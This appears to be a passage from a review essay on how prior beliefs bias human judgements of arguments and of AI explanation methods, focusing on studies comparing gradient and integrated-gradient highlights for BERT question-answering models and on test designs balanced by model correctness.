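Neither study with detailed figures found an interaction between belief and argument quality. Belief shifted ratings of good and bad arguments by similar amounts. If the same is true of machine explanations, belief need not change which of two methods scores higher, as long as people with similar beliefs judge both methods on the same answers. Belief could change the ranking if one method's explanations accompanied believable answers more often than the other's.

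### Judging whether a reason supports a claim

A participant rating an argument's "quality" might reasonably consider whether its conclusion is true. Wolfe and Kurby asked the narrower question of whether the reason supported the claim. They ran three experiments with 40, 118 and 173 university students, who had earlier said whether they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline children and that watching television violence causes real violence.

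The students judged 40 one-sentence arguments about these topics, half of them sound. One sound argument was that spanking works because methodologically sound studies have shown that it reduces aggression. One unsound argument was that television violence causes real violence because children who watch it often comment on the shows. This reason may be true, but it is irrelevant to the claim.

Students distinguished sound from unsound arguments better than chance, though often not by much. In the first experiment, for the claim about television violence, their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.82 for arguments against and 0.45 for arguments in favour. In all three experiments, students were more willing to accept arguments for claims they believed, whether or not the arguments were sound. Wolfe and Kurby found no evidence that belief changed sensitivity. The second experiment also included people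 with neutral views, who distinguished sound from unsound arguments no better than the others.

In the third experiment, students also took a reasoning test made up of questions from the American law school admission test. Students with higher scores were more sensitive to soundness, but belief shifted their response bias about as much as everyone else's. By contrast, in the experiment by Trippas, Handley and Verde with syllogisms, the shift was much smaller among higher scorers. However, students with higher sensitivity showed less bias on arguments in favour of spanking in the second and third experiments.

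The finding on sensitivity is less certain than the one on response bias. Each student judged only five sound and five unsound arguments for each side of a topic, so individual estimates of d′ were rough, and the analysis could have missed a modest effect of belief. The arguments were also much shorter than most written rationales and covered only two topics.

### How the choice of analysis changes the result

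In the 2023 conference abstract *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann reported two analyses of the same ratings with different results. A linear mixed model, which treated the rating scale as continuous and the effect of belief as linear, gave no evidence of an interaction between belief and argument quality. When they reduced each six-point rating to one of two categories and applied signal detection theory, they found an interaction in a direction they had not expected. People with stronger beliefs were better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones.

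Deans-Browne and Singmann suggested that the disagreement might come from the models' assumptions, since signal detection theory allows a nonlinear relationship. In an invented example, people with neutral views accept 60% of good arguments and 40% of bad ones, while people who strongly agree with the conclusions accept 95% and 75%. The gap is 20 percentage points in both groups, so the raw percentages show no interaction. But d′ is 0.51 for the neutral group and 0.97 for the other, because a given gap in percentages corresponds to a larger difference in d′ near the ends of the scale. With syllogisms, the risk was instead that equal sensitivity could produce an interaction in the raw percentages.

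A researcher comparing explanations could therefore conclude from the same data either that strong beliefs sharpen people's judgement of quality or that they leave it unchanged. Reducing six confidence levels to two also discards information and makes the result depend on where the researcher divides the scale. The method that Trippas and colleagues used for syllogisms would avoid that loss because it keeps all the levels, but it still assumes a particular distribution of impressions.

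Wolfe and Kurby also used signal detection theory and found no effect of belief on sensitivity, so the choice between linear and signal detection models cannot explain all the differences between studies. For everyday arguments, the evidence consistently indicates that belief makes people more lenient, but the findings about its effect on sensitivity are mixed.

### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome arguments

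In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people evaluate arguments they disagree with. They proposed that reading an argument automatically brings some of the reader's beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, readers deliberately search memory for material against it, and the objections lower their rating of the argument. Readers who agree skip this search and are more likely to take the argument at face value.

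In their first experiment, 54 students rated the strength of arguments on both sides of seven issues, including the death penalty and hitting children. They had stated their beliefs four to six weeks earlier. The instructions told them to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise and stressed that this was different from agreeing with it. On five of the seven issues, students with firm views took significantly longer to read arguments they disagreed with and still rated them about half as strong as those they agreed with. The exceptions were the execution of minors and random alcohol checks on drivers, which the students said they knew relatively little about.

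The students then had three minutes to write their thoughts about one conclusion on each issue. On most issues they wrote more when they disagreed, and most of what they wrote was objections. A second experiment gave 85 students with similar knowledge of the death penalty a single argument about it. Those who disagreed listed 5.2 thoughts on average, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings rated the argument lower and more often repeated an objection in different words.

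These results count against the simpler explanation that people just know more arguments for their own side. If that were the only reason, they should have about as many thoughts about an argument whether they agreed or disagreed with it, though most of those thoughts would favour their own view. The evidence that objections cause low ratings is weaker, because students listed their thoughts after giving the ratings. Unfamiliar arguments could also partly explain the longer reading times. Edwards and Smith thought unfamiliarity was unlikely to be the main cause, but they did not measure it directly.

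Closer scrutiny does not necessarily produce better judgement. Edwards and Smith wrote all their arguments to be moderately strong, so they could not test whether slower readers were better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. Wolfe and Kurby tested this ability, though without timing the students, and found that students were no better at it when the claims were unwelcome. Both studies' results would make sense if people looked for objections to the conclusion instead of checking whether the reason supported it, which would lower their ratings of good and bad arguments alike. A participant who spends a long time on a machine explanation may likewise be thinking mostly about why the answer is wrong.

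Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also tested whether arguments people agree with seem better because readers add supporting facts they already know. If so, people should more often remember reading statements they agree with, including ones that were not in the argument. A surprise memory test did not show this pattern consistently across good and inconsistent arguments, even though beliefs had affected the ratings of both.

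### When prior beliefs are a reasonable guide

Someone shown a proof that 1 = 2 can conclude that the proof is wrong before finding the mistake. A weaker version of this reasoning applies to any improbable conclusion. Good arguments lead to false conclusions less often than bad arguments do, so a conclusion that is probably false is some evidence that the argument is flawed. On this view, at least part of what psychologists call belief bias is sensible.

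Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced graduate students and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy both rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, cite this work as a case in which people's reasoning appears consistent with rational principles.

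Suppose a reader thinks that a new drug study is as likely to be sound as flawed. A sound study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, while a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. Let b be the reader's prior belief that the drug works. If the study reports that it does, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the study is sound:

P(sound | report) = [0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)] / [0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) + 0.5]

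A reader who was 80% sure that the drug works should now think the study is 60% likely to be sound, while a reader who was 20% sure should think it is 34% likely. Neither has made a mistake, even though they disagree about the study's quality.

Jern and colleagues apply similar reasoning to people who become more confident in opposite views after seeing the same evidence. They show that this cannot happen to rational people if the evidence depends only on which hypothesis is true and they agree on how likely it is under each one. It can happen if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about.

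In one example from Jern and colleagues, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. Bob's beliefs are the reverse. Both assume that studies are usually right if the experts are right, but are no better than a coin toss if the experts are wrong, because researchers' biases affect the results. After two studies with opposite findings, Alice should become about 88% sure and Bob about 12%. Jern and colleagues claim only that earlier experiments cannot rule out that participants reasoned like this.

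This defence works when the question is whether a conclusion is true or whether its source is reliable. The strength of support is a different matter. Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, measure it with a likelihood ratio:

x = P(argument | claim false) / P(argument | claim true)

A smaller x means stronger support, and the prior probability of the claim does not appear in the formula. Baccini and Hartmann represent a biased person as using a distorted ratio instead:

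x′ = x × 2(1 − b)^γ / [b^γ + (1 − b)^γ]

Here b is the person's prior belief in the claim, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how b distorts the ratio. Suppose an argument has x = 1/2, so that it favours the claim by two to one, and γ is 1/2. Someone who was 80% sure of the claim treats the argument as favouring it by three to one, while someone who was 20% sure treats it as favouring the claim by only 1.5 to one. The first person ends up 92% sure instead of 89%, and the second 27% sure instead of 33%.

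Baccini and Hartmann argue that using the distorted ratio can be rational if people also learn how well the claim fits their other beliefs. However, that fit is a second piece of evidence, and a participant asked to judge the argument alone should leave it out. Including it may also count the same belief twice because, as Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge, a claim's fit with other beliefs helps determine how probable it seemed initially.

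Whether relying on belief is an error therefore depends on the question researchers ask. A judge in an AI debate who has to decide which answer is true should use everything they know. Edwards and Smith, Wolfe and Kurby, and Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues all asked how well the reasons supported the conclusion. Background knowledge can legitimately help answer that question, for instance by showing whether a reason is relevant, but the probability of the conclusion should not be counted again as support from the reasons. The defence of relying on belief is more persuasive for ratings of general "quality", which could reasonably include whether the conclusion is true.

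Prior belief is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Suppose researchers apply a highlighting method after the model has answered, and its highlights are faithful equally often for right and wrong answers. Then learning that an answer is wrong does not change the probability that the highlights are faithful.

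## A controlled comparison of two explanation methods in which the ranking changed

González and colleagues tested whether prior beliefs could affect which of two methods for explaining a language-processing model does better in a human evaluation, which, as far as they knew, nobody had examined before. They compared both methods on two tasks, forward prediction and model selection, and in each task they varied how well participants could do just by knowing the right answer. In their main analysis, one method did better than the other in the usual version of both tasks, but worse when knowing the right answer was less useful.

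González and colleagues had reasons to doubt earlier evaluations. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, gave people LIME explanations and asked them to predict how a model would classify product reviews. González and colleagues suspected that participants had simply judged the reviews themselves, because the model mostly agreed with human judgement and there was no practice phase in which to learn how the explanations related to its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, added a practice phase, but people who have practised on an accurate model can still fall back on their own answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, had asked participants to choose between a sensible model and one that relied on obviously irrelevant clues, so participants could pick the better model by looking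 for the one that matched their own thinking.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Both methods are forms of feature attribution, and both use gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes when an input changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. If S(x) is the model's score for a class when it receives image x, then close to a particular image x₀ a linear formula approximates the score:

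S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

Each number in w corresponds to one pixel value. A large number, positive or negative, means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot, so the method uses the number's size as the pixel's importance. Researchers often call this method "vanilla gradients" to distinguish it from later refinements.

A language model represents each word or word piece as several hundred numbers, so the gradient also contains several hundred numbers per word, and researchers have to reduce them to a single importance score. They can add up the absolute values (the L1 norm), calculate the length of the vector (the L2 norm), or take a plain average, in which positive and negative numbers cancel out. A reading-comprehension model produces two scores for each position in the passage, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. González and colleagues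 therefore calculated importance for both, and the two sets of highlighted words often overlapped.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a weakness of the simpler method. A gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the actual input. For example, a function might equal x until x reaches 1 and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is 0 and the input gets no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

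Integrated gradients start from a baseline input x′ that represents missing information, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, i picks out one input value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a series of points, usually 20 to 300. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every word's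 numbers are zero.

The method's developers defended it with mathematical axioms because no empirical test they could think of could separate an explanation method's faults from the model's. Testing on people adds another possible source of error, the participants' beliefs.

### The models and the distractor sentences

González and colleagues used three models based on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to specific tasks. Their questions were about Wikipedia passages and came from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. Answers in this dataset are usually scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words an answer shares with the gold answer.

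HIGH was a standard version of BERT trained on the dataset, with an F1 of .79. MEDIUM, a smaller six-layer model trained to imitate BERT, scored about 20 points lower. LOW had the same design as HIGH but was trained to find the last word of the question and answer with the first place it appeared in the passage. Its F1 was about .90 against the answers this rule gives, but only .17 against the gold answers. LOW had to be a neural network because gradient methods need one, although an ordinary program could have applied the rule perfectly.

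The belief-only strategy therefore usually works for HIGH and fails for LOW. The study also separated the model's answers from the right ones by using passages with added distractor sentences, taken from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). One question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives the answer, John Elway. The distractor states that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. With the distractor added, a model that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

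Jia and Liang produced such sentences with a program that replaced key words in the question with opposites or similar names and numbers, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the true answer. Across 16 models, average F1 fell from 75 to 36 on a 100-point scale with the distractor that lowered each model's score the most. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on distractors selected in this way. A randomly chosen distractor is a fairer test of whether the sentences mislead people, and with one, human F1 fell only to 89.2.

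The distractors had less effect on the models that González and colleagues used. HIGH's F1 fell from .79 to .66, so the right answer was still a good guess. LOW's fell from .17 to .15. Jia and Liang put the distractor at the end of the passage, and LOW picks the first occurrence of a word, so a distractor can change its answer only if the word does not appear earlier.

### Experiment 1: predicting the model's answer

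González and colleagues recruited 123 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw either HIGH or LOW, with either ordinary passages or passages containing distractors, and with highlights from gradients, highlights from integrated gradients, or no highlights. This made 12 groups of about ten people.

Each participant answered 35 of 120 questions. For each question, they marked the shortest stretch of text they thought the model had chosen. The interface then locked their answer and revealed the model's, so every group could learn from feedback. Because people often did not mark the exact words, the researchers judged by hand whether each answer matched the model's answer and whether it matched the gold answer. Accuracy with highlights rose at around the 15th question, so the researchers treated the first 15 as practice and analysed the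 remaining 20.

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the model and the percentage that matched the gold answer. An answer can match both.

| Model and passages | No highlights: model | No highlights: gold | Gradients: model | Gradients: gold | Integrated gradients: model | Integrated gradients: gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH, ordinary | 45% | 46% | 79% | 81% | 84% | 88% |
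| HIGH, distractors | 38% | 48% | 49% | 60% | 52% | 35% |
| LOW, ordinary | 16% | 48% | 69% | 6% | 58% | 22% |
| LOW, distractors | 12% | 34% | 72% | 15% | 63% | 18% |

Both kinds of highlights helped people predict the model. The improvement was statistically significant in every case except gradient highlights for HIGH with distractors. Without highlights, people did not work out LOW's simple rule, even though they saw its answer after every question.

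Most earlier evaluations resembled the test of HIGH on ordinary passages, where integrated gradients led gradients by 84% to 79%. A researcher who ran only that test and knew the theoretical advantages of integrated gradients might well have recommended it. With LOW, gradients led by 69% to 58% on ordinary passages and by 72% to 63% with distractors. González and colleagues concluded that the ranking reversed when people could no longer rely on their beliefs. They report that the 11-point lead for gradients was statistically significant, but they don't claim this for the five-point lead of integrated gradients.

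The results with distractors fit this conclusion less well. Distractors should also make prior belief less useful, yet integrated gradients still led for HIGH, 52% to 49%. The ranking depended on the model and hardly changed with the passages. This is only weak evidence against the belief explanation, because the distractors did not often change HIGH's answers.

### The effect of leaving out the first 15 questions

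An appendix to the study reports results for all 35 questions, and in those results gradients lead in all four conditions. Comparing them with the results for the last 20 questions gives an estimate for the first 15:

First 15 = (35 × all 35 − 20 × last 20) / 15

The estimates could be wrong by a few points, because the published figures are rounded and average over questions instead of over individual answers.

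| Model and passages | First 15: gradients | First 15: integrated | Last 20: gradients | Last 20: integrated | All 35: gradients | All 35: integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH, ordinary | 86% | 54% | 79% | 84% | 82% | 71% |
| HIGH, distractors | 68% | 38% | 49% | 52% | 57% | 46% |
| LOW, ordinary | 57% | 2% | 69% | 58% | 64% | 34% |
| LOW, distractors | 51% | 0% | 72% | 63% | 63% | 36% |

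Integrated gradients therefore led for HIGH only after people had practised. Leaving out practice questions is reasonable for finding out which method serves experienced users. However, the researchers chose the cutoff after seeing how accuracy changed, and the choice favours whichever method takes longer to learn. They acknowledge that integrated gradients seemed to need more training. With LOW, the accuracy of people who used integrated gradients rose from almost zero to about 60%, and some may still have been improving when the experiment ended. After another 35 questions, integrated gradients might have led for LOW as well, so that again there would have been no reversal.

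Both analyses support a weaker claim, that on ordinary passages gradients did better relative to integrated gradients with LOW than with HIGH. Over all 35 questions, gradients led by 30 points with LOW and 11 with HIGH, a difference of 19 points. Over the last 20, they led by 11 points with LOW and trailed by five with HIGH, a difference of 16.

González and colleagues did not test whether that change was larger than chance would produce, which would have required testing the interaction between method and model. They used a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the groups differ, and then compared the groups in pairs. A significant difference for LOW and a smaller difference in the other direction for HIGH do not establish that the two differences differ from each other.

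The analysis also used the average accuracy for each question, which makes the sample look larger than it was. The same ten or so people answered all the questions in a condition, and anyone who worked out LOW's rule could get nearly every later question right. A lead of 69% to 58% could come from one more person in ten working out the rule. People with integrated gradients also worked faster on LOW, taking 17 seconds per question over the last 20 questions on ordinary passages, compared with 33 for people with gradients. The faster group may have learned a quick way to apply the rule, or more of its members may have been in a hurry.

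### Why people without highlights predicted HIGH so poorly

HIGH was right on about 75% of the questions, so the belief-only strategy would have matched its answers about that often. Participants without highlights matched them only 45% of the time and gave the gold answer only 46% of the time. The questions were probably not too hard for them. When Jia and Liang asked crowdworkers for the right answers to similar questions, human F1 was 92.6, although that figure combines three people's answers to each question.

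These participants seem to have relied on their own answers at first and then stopped. By the same calculation as before, in the first 15 questions they gave the gold answer about 74% of the time and matched HIGH about 64% of the time. González and colleagues suggest that people who see a mostly accurate model make some mistakes start to expect more, but don't know when they will happen. Anyone who then tries to guess when the model will be wrong will often replace a right prediction with a wrong one. The instructions may have encouraged this by stressing that the task was not to give the right answer. Boredom is another possible explanation, since participants received $5.25 however well they did.

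The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what participants can score from belief alone, and using it as the baseline exaggerates the benefit of highlights. Integrated gradients improved prediction of HIGH by 39 points over 45%, but by only nine over the 75% available to someone who always gives the right answer. For gradients, the improvement falls from 34 points to four. This supports the general warning about accurate models, but it does not show that participants relied on belief to get their scores.

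People learned something about HIGH from the highlights beyond the right answers. If the model was right on 75% of the questions, a score of 84% requires matching its wrong answers on at least another 9% of the questions, which is more than a third of its mistakes. For gradients, the same reasoning gives at least a sixth. These are minimums, so they don't show which method revealed mistakes better.

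### Whether LOW's rule favours gradients

The reversal might have nothing to do with beliefs if gradients are better at revealing a rule like LOW's. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested how well explanation methods find such rules, without using human judges. They inserted invented words that determined the correct label into film reviews and online comments, then trained BERT to classify the texts. The label depended on a single word in some cases, and in others on two words appearing together or on their order.

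The trained models were almost perfectly accurate on texts where only the invented words indicated the label, while models without this training scored 50%. Bastings and colleagues therefore knew which words mattered to the models and could count how many of those words each method ranked at the top.

| Method, applied to BERT | Share of top-ranked words that belonged to the rule |
|---|---|
| Gradients, L1 or L2 norm | 87–100% |
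| Gradients, plain average | 34–46% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29–59% |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline tested | 47–99% |

When the gradient for each word was reduced to one number by taking its norm, gradients were the best method for finding simple word rules in BERT. LOW is a BERT model that follows a simple word rule, so the highlights from gradients may actually have been better. But González and colleagues don't say how they reduced the gradient to one number per word or which baseline they used for integrated gradients, and both choices make a large difference. The rules also differ, because LOW has to find a word from the question in the passage, while the classifiers only had to detect invented words. In an older type of network, integrated gradients usually did better than gradients at finding rules that involved two words, so gradients are not better for every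 model.

Because LOW's rule is known, researchers could check this explanation without participants by counting how often each method highlighted the last word of the question and its first occurrence in the passage. If gradients did so more often, people had better information with them. The reversal would then result from how well each method suits each model, and beliefs might have played no part in it. The result would still be a reason to distrust tests that use only accurate models, since the test with HIGH would have missed a real difference in quality.

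People's beliefs seem to have affected their answers when the highlights did not help. For LOW on ordinary passages, people with integrated gradients matched the model 11 points less often than people with gradients, and gave the gold answer 16 points more often. They apparently fell back on the right answer when they could not work out the model's. This explains what people answered when they failed to predict LOW, but not why integrated gradients made LOW harder to predict.

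### Experiment 2: choosing the better model

In the model selection experiment, 48 people judged 30 questions each. The two models' highlights appeared in random order, and after each choice participants described how the worse model failed. Some participants compared HIGH with LOW, as in earlier studies, and the rest compared HIGH with MEDIUM. Each participant also saw only one of the two explanation methods, which made four groups of about 12 people.

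Knowing the right answer should help much less in the comparison with MEDIUM. Suppose a participant can tell from the highlights what each model answered. The participant picks whichever model is right, and tosses a coin if both are right or both are wrong. The expected share of correct choices is then:

½ + ½ × (accuracy of HIGH − accuracy of the other model)

HIGH was right on about 75% of questions and LOW on about 15%, so this strategy would succeed 80% of the time. MEDIUM's F1 was about 20 points lower than HIGH's. If the difference in accuracy was roughly the same, the strategy would succeed 60% of the time for MEDIUM.

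| Comparison | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Estimate for knowing only the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH and LOW | 89% | 95% | 80% |
| HIGH and MEDIUM | 85% | 52% | 60% |

When participants compared HIGH with LOW, gradients trailed integrated gradients by six points, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they compared HIGH with MEDIUM, gradients led by 33 points (p < .001), and people with integrated gradients did barely better than chance. González and colleagues again tested each comparison separately and did not test the change between them. However, this change is much larger than any in the first experiment, and they report no excluded questions. The second experiment is therefore better evidence that a ranking of explanation methods can depend on which models researchers choose.

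González and colleagues concluded that participants comparing HIGH with MEDIUM could no longer rely on belief and had to think analytically. The researchers also assigned each of the 1,440 written comments to one category, and the results complicate this conclusion. When participants compared HIGH with LOW, about 70–80% of comments were generic, such as that one model was right and the other wrong. When they compared HIGH with MEDIUM using gradients, about half were still generic. A participant who writes that a model is wrong has probably compared its highlights with an answer they already believe. Knowing the right answer would not be enough to reach 85%, but people evidently continued to use it.

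With integrated gradients, about half of the comments on HIGH and MEDIUM complained about irrelevant highlights, compared with about 15% for gradients. Participants objected to highlighted punctuation in the question, or to a model that had marked the answer "but also too much unneeded info". So although replacing LOW with MEDIUM made beliefs about the answer less useful, people still judged the highlights by their beliefs about which words should matter.

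*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) later found a similar effect on ratings. Participants rated highlights chosen by people above those from integrated gradients, but only when the answer was correct. The authors suggest that people compare highlights with the ones they expect to see, and call this "explanation confirmation bias". While preparing the study, the authors had noticed this bias in themselves when they thought highly of machine highlights that marked the words they would have chosen.

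The scoring may also have penalised some sensible choices, because HIGH always counted as the better model, even on questions that HIGH got wrong and MEDIUM got right. A participant who saw that MEDIUM had the better answer to such a question would have lost a point for choosing it. This affects both methods equally only if their highlights reveal the models' answers equally well.

### How far belief bias explains the change

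Neither experiment measured what participants believed. The researchers used the gold answer as a stand-in, which is reasonable for factual questions about a short passage, although people sometimes misread it. A bigger problem is that each control also changed something else. Replacing HIGH with LOW changed the rule the highlights had to reveal, and replacing LOW with MEDIUM narrowed the quality gap and introduced a smaller network whose highlights may look different for technical reasons.

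Belief could still have affected the ranking in a way that fits most of the results. Highlights from integrated gradients may have contained the model's answer among many distracting words. When HIGH answered a question about a date, participants could pick out the one highlighted phrase that looked like a date. With LOW, the same expectation would lead them away from an answer such as "recorded". Distracting highlights would then do little harm with an accurate model and much more with a poor one. This would explain why integrated gradients took longer to learn and drew many complaints about irrelevant words, but neither experiment tested it.

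A weakness of the forward prediction task is that if the answer is among the highlighted words, people can find it without understanding why the model chose it. González and colleagues limited both methods to the ten highest-scoring words, which controls how much each method highlights but not whether the answer is included. None of their groups saw random or uninformative highlights. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) included such a group in a forward prediction test with images, to check whether explanations help merely by making people pay more attention. That group did worse than participants who saw no highlights. Attention alone is therefore unlikely to explain the large improvements with LOW, though a result from images may not apply to text.

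People may also misread highlights for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that a word's length, position, capitalisation and frequency affected how important people thought the word was to the model. Two methods could therefore receive different scores just because they tend to highlight different kinds of words.

People's predictions of LOW's answers are much better evidence about faithfulness than their choices between HIGH and MEDIUM. LOW's answers were rarely right, so people who predicted them correctly 69% of the time had learned something true about the model. If HIGH and MEDIUM both gave weight to punctuation and scattered words, faithful highlights would look irrelevant and make the two models hard to tell apart. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients were the more faithful method,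 and suggest that engineers might have made better use of them than crowdworkers did. A score of 52% is a serious problem for a company choosing highlights to show the public, whether or not the highlights are faithful, but it gives an engineer looking for faults in a model less reason to reject the method.

Replacing human participants with language models does not avoid the problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines tests in which one language model uses explanations to predict another's output. Its results are consistent with the predicting model relying heavily on prior knowledge of the task. Anonymising the task was meant to limit this reliance, but uninformative explanations could then score well by giving away the label, much as highlights can give away an answer.

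González and colleagues recommend testing explanations on models of varying quality. They also suggest removing ambiguous questions, paying participants for accuracy, and using made-up subjects that nobody has beliefs about. Their own data would allow a more direct test of the role of belief. HIGH got about a quarter of its questions wrong, so researchers could compare the two methods separately on its right and wrong answers while keeping the model and methods the same. If belief caused the reversal, integrated gradients should do better than the other method on the right answers and worse on the wrong ones.

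## Prediction tests that separate knowing the model from knowing the answer

Predicting a model's answer differs from giving the right answer only on questions the model gets wrong. González and colleagues got more of these questions mainly by using weaker models, but this also changed what the highlights had to show. Researchers can instead keep the same model and choose more questions that it gets wrong.

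### What belief alone can score

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model is right with probability q, the participant's own answer is right with probability k, and whether one is right tells you nothing about the other. A participant who follows the belief-only strategy matches the model when both are right or both are wrong:

P(match) = qk + (1 − q)(1 − k)

With k at .9, this participant matches the model 74% of the time if q is .8, 50% if q is .5, and 26% if q is .2. Rearranging the formula shows where the advantage comes from:

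P(match) = ½ + 2(q − ½)(k − ½)

The second term is the amount by which belief raises or lowers prediction accuracy relative to chance. It is zero when q is ½, whatever the participant knows. Researchers can meet that condition even with an accurate model by testing people on equal numbers of its right and wrong answers, which is called balancing by model correctness. The term is also zero when k is ½. Invented tasks, in which nobody knows the right answer beforehand, are designed to meet this second condition.

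When there are only two possible answers, balancing the model's correct and incorrect answers is safer than using a poor model. If q is .2, a participant who notices that the model is usually wrong can give the opposite of what they believe and score 74%. The weak model in the study by González and colleagues avoided this problem because a passage contains many possible wrong answers. Using equal numbers of positive and negative reviews prevents people from scoring well by always saying "positive", but those who answer only from their own beliefs still score 74% when q is .8.

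The formula assumes that people and models make mistakes independently, which is often untrue. A sarcastic film review may mislead both. Let k₁ be the participant's accuracy on questions the model gets right, and k₀ their accuracy on questions it gets wrong. In a balanced test:

P(match) = ½ + ½(k₁ − k₀)

Balancing a test so that the model is right on half the items removes the advantage of knowing the right answer, but participants who make the same mistakes as the model can still score above chance. For example, on a test with two possible answers per item, a participant might always predict that the model will give the answer they believe is correct. If they are right on 95% of the items the model gets right and 75% of those it gets wrong, they will score 60%. The problem could be worse when participants have only intuitions about the answers. If both the participant and the model predict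 high incomes for graduates, they will be wrong about the same low-paid graduates, and the participant will seem to understand the model.

Balancing also doesn't make people use the explanation. If half the participants ignore it, an explanation that improves predictions by 20 points for those who use it improves the average by only 10, which makes a real difference between two methods harder to detect.

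### Five controls in one experiment

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal combined balancing with four other controls. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The review model was right about 81% of the time. On a random sample of reviews, a participant with k = .9 would have matched its predictions about 75% of the time from belief alone.

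In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the correct label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measured how much the explanations helped.

The first round is a no-explanation baseline, which measures how well students could predict the model's output from their beliefs and the plain examples. Testing the same people twice prevents one method from looking better because its group happened to know more. Hase and Bansal also withheld explanations for the test inputs, because some explanations reveal the answer. Their LIME display included an estimate of the model's output, which a student could have copied.

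The test contained equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. A screening test checked that students understood this. Anyone who knows that the model is wrong on half the items has little reason to keep giving their own answer as their prediction of the model's.

In a second test, students saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The explanation could stay on the screen because it concerned only the original input. Students could simply assume that the prediction would stay the same, so the researchers chose alterations that changed it half the time.

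The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had marked "funny" and "moment" as positive words, which suggested the prediction would not change. Students with LIME or prototype explanations gave five correct responses out of six, compared with three of six beforehand. A student who relied on their own reading of the review would probably have predicted "negative".

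Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor lists features that together make the model's prediction very likely. Prototype explanations show a similar known case, and decision boundary explanations show a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The composite method combines LIME and the other three. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both subjects.

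| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 8 to 13 points either side of these figures. Even if no method worked, one of 20 comparisons would on average be significant by chance. The results therefore don't support a confident ranking of the methods, and they don't show that the unsuccessful ones were useless.

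Students predicted the models' outputs on new inputs with about 70% accuracy before they saw any explanations. That is well above the 50% expected if they relied only on their own beliefs about the right answer and their mistakes were independent of the models'. They may have learned from the examples or made some of the same mistakes as the models. Either advantage was already present in this first round, so subtracting its score from the score after explanations should remove most of it.

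Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons on a seven-point scale, and were told to ignore whether the model was right. Average ratings were still lower when the model was wrong, by 0.3 points for reviews and 0.45 for incomes. Belief bias would produce such a gap, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ratings did not detectably predict whether a student would correctly guess the model's output for an altered input. The composite method received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve students' predictions.

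### Whether the objections to this design hold

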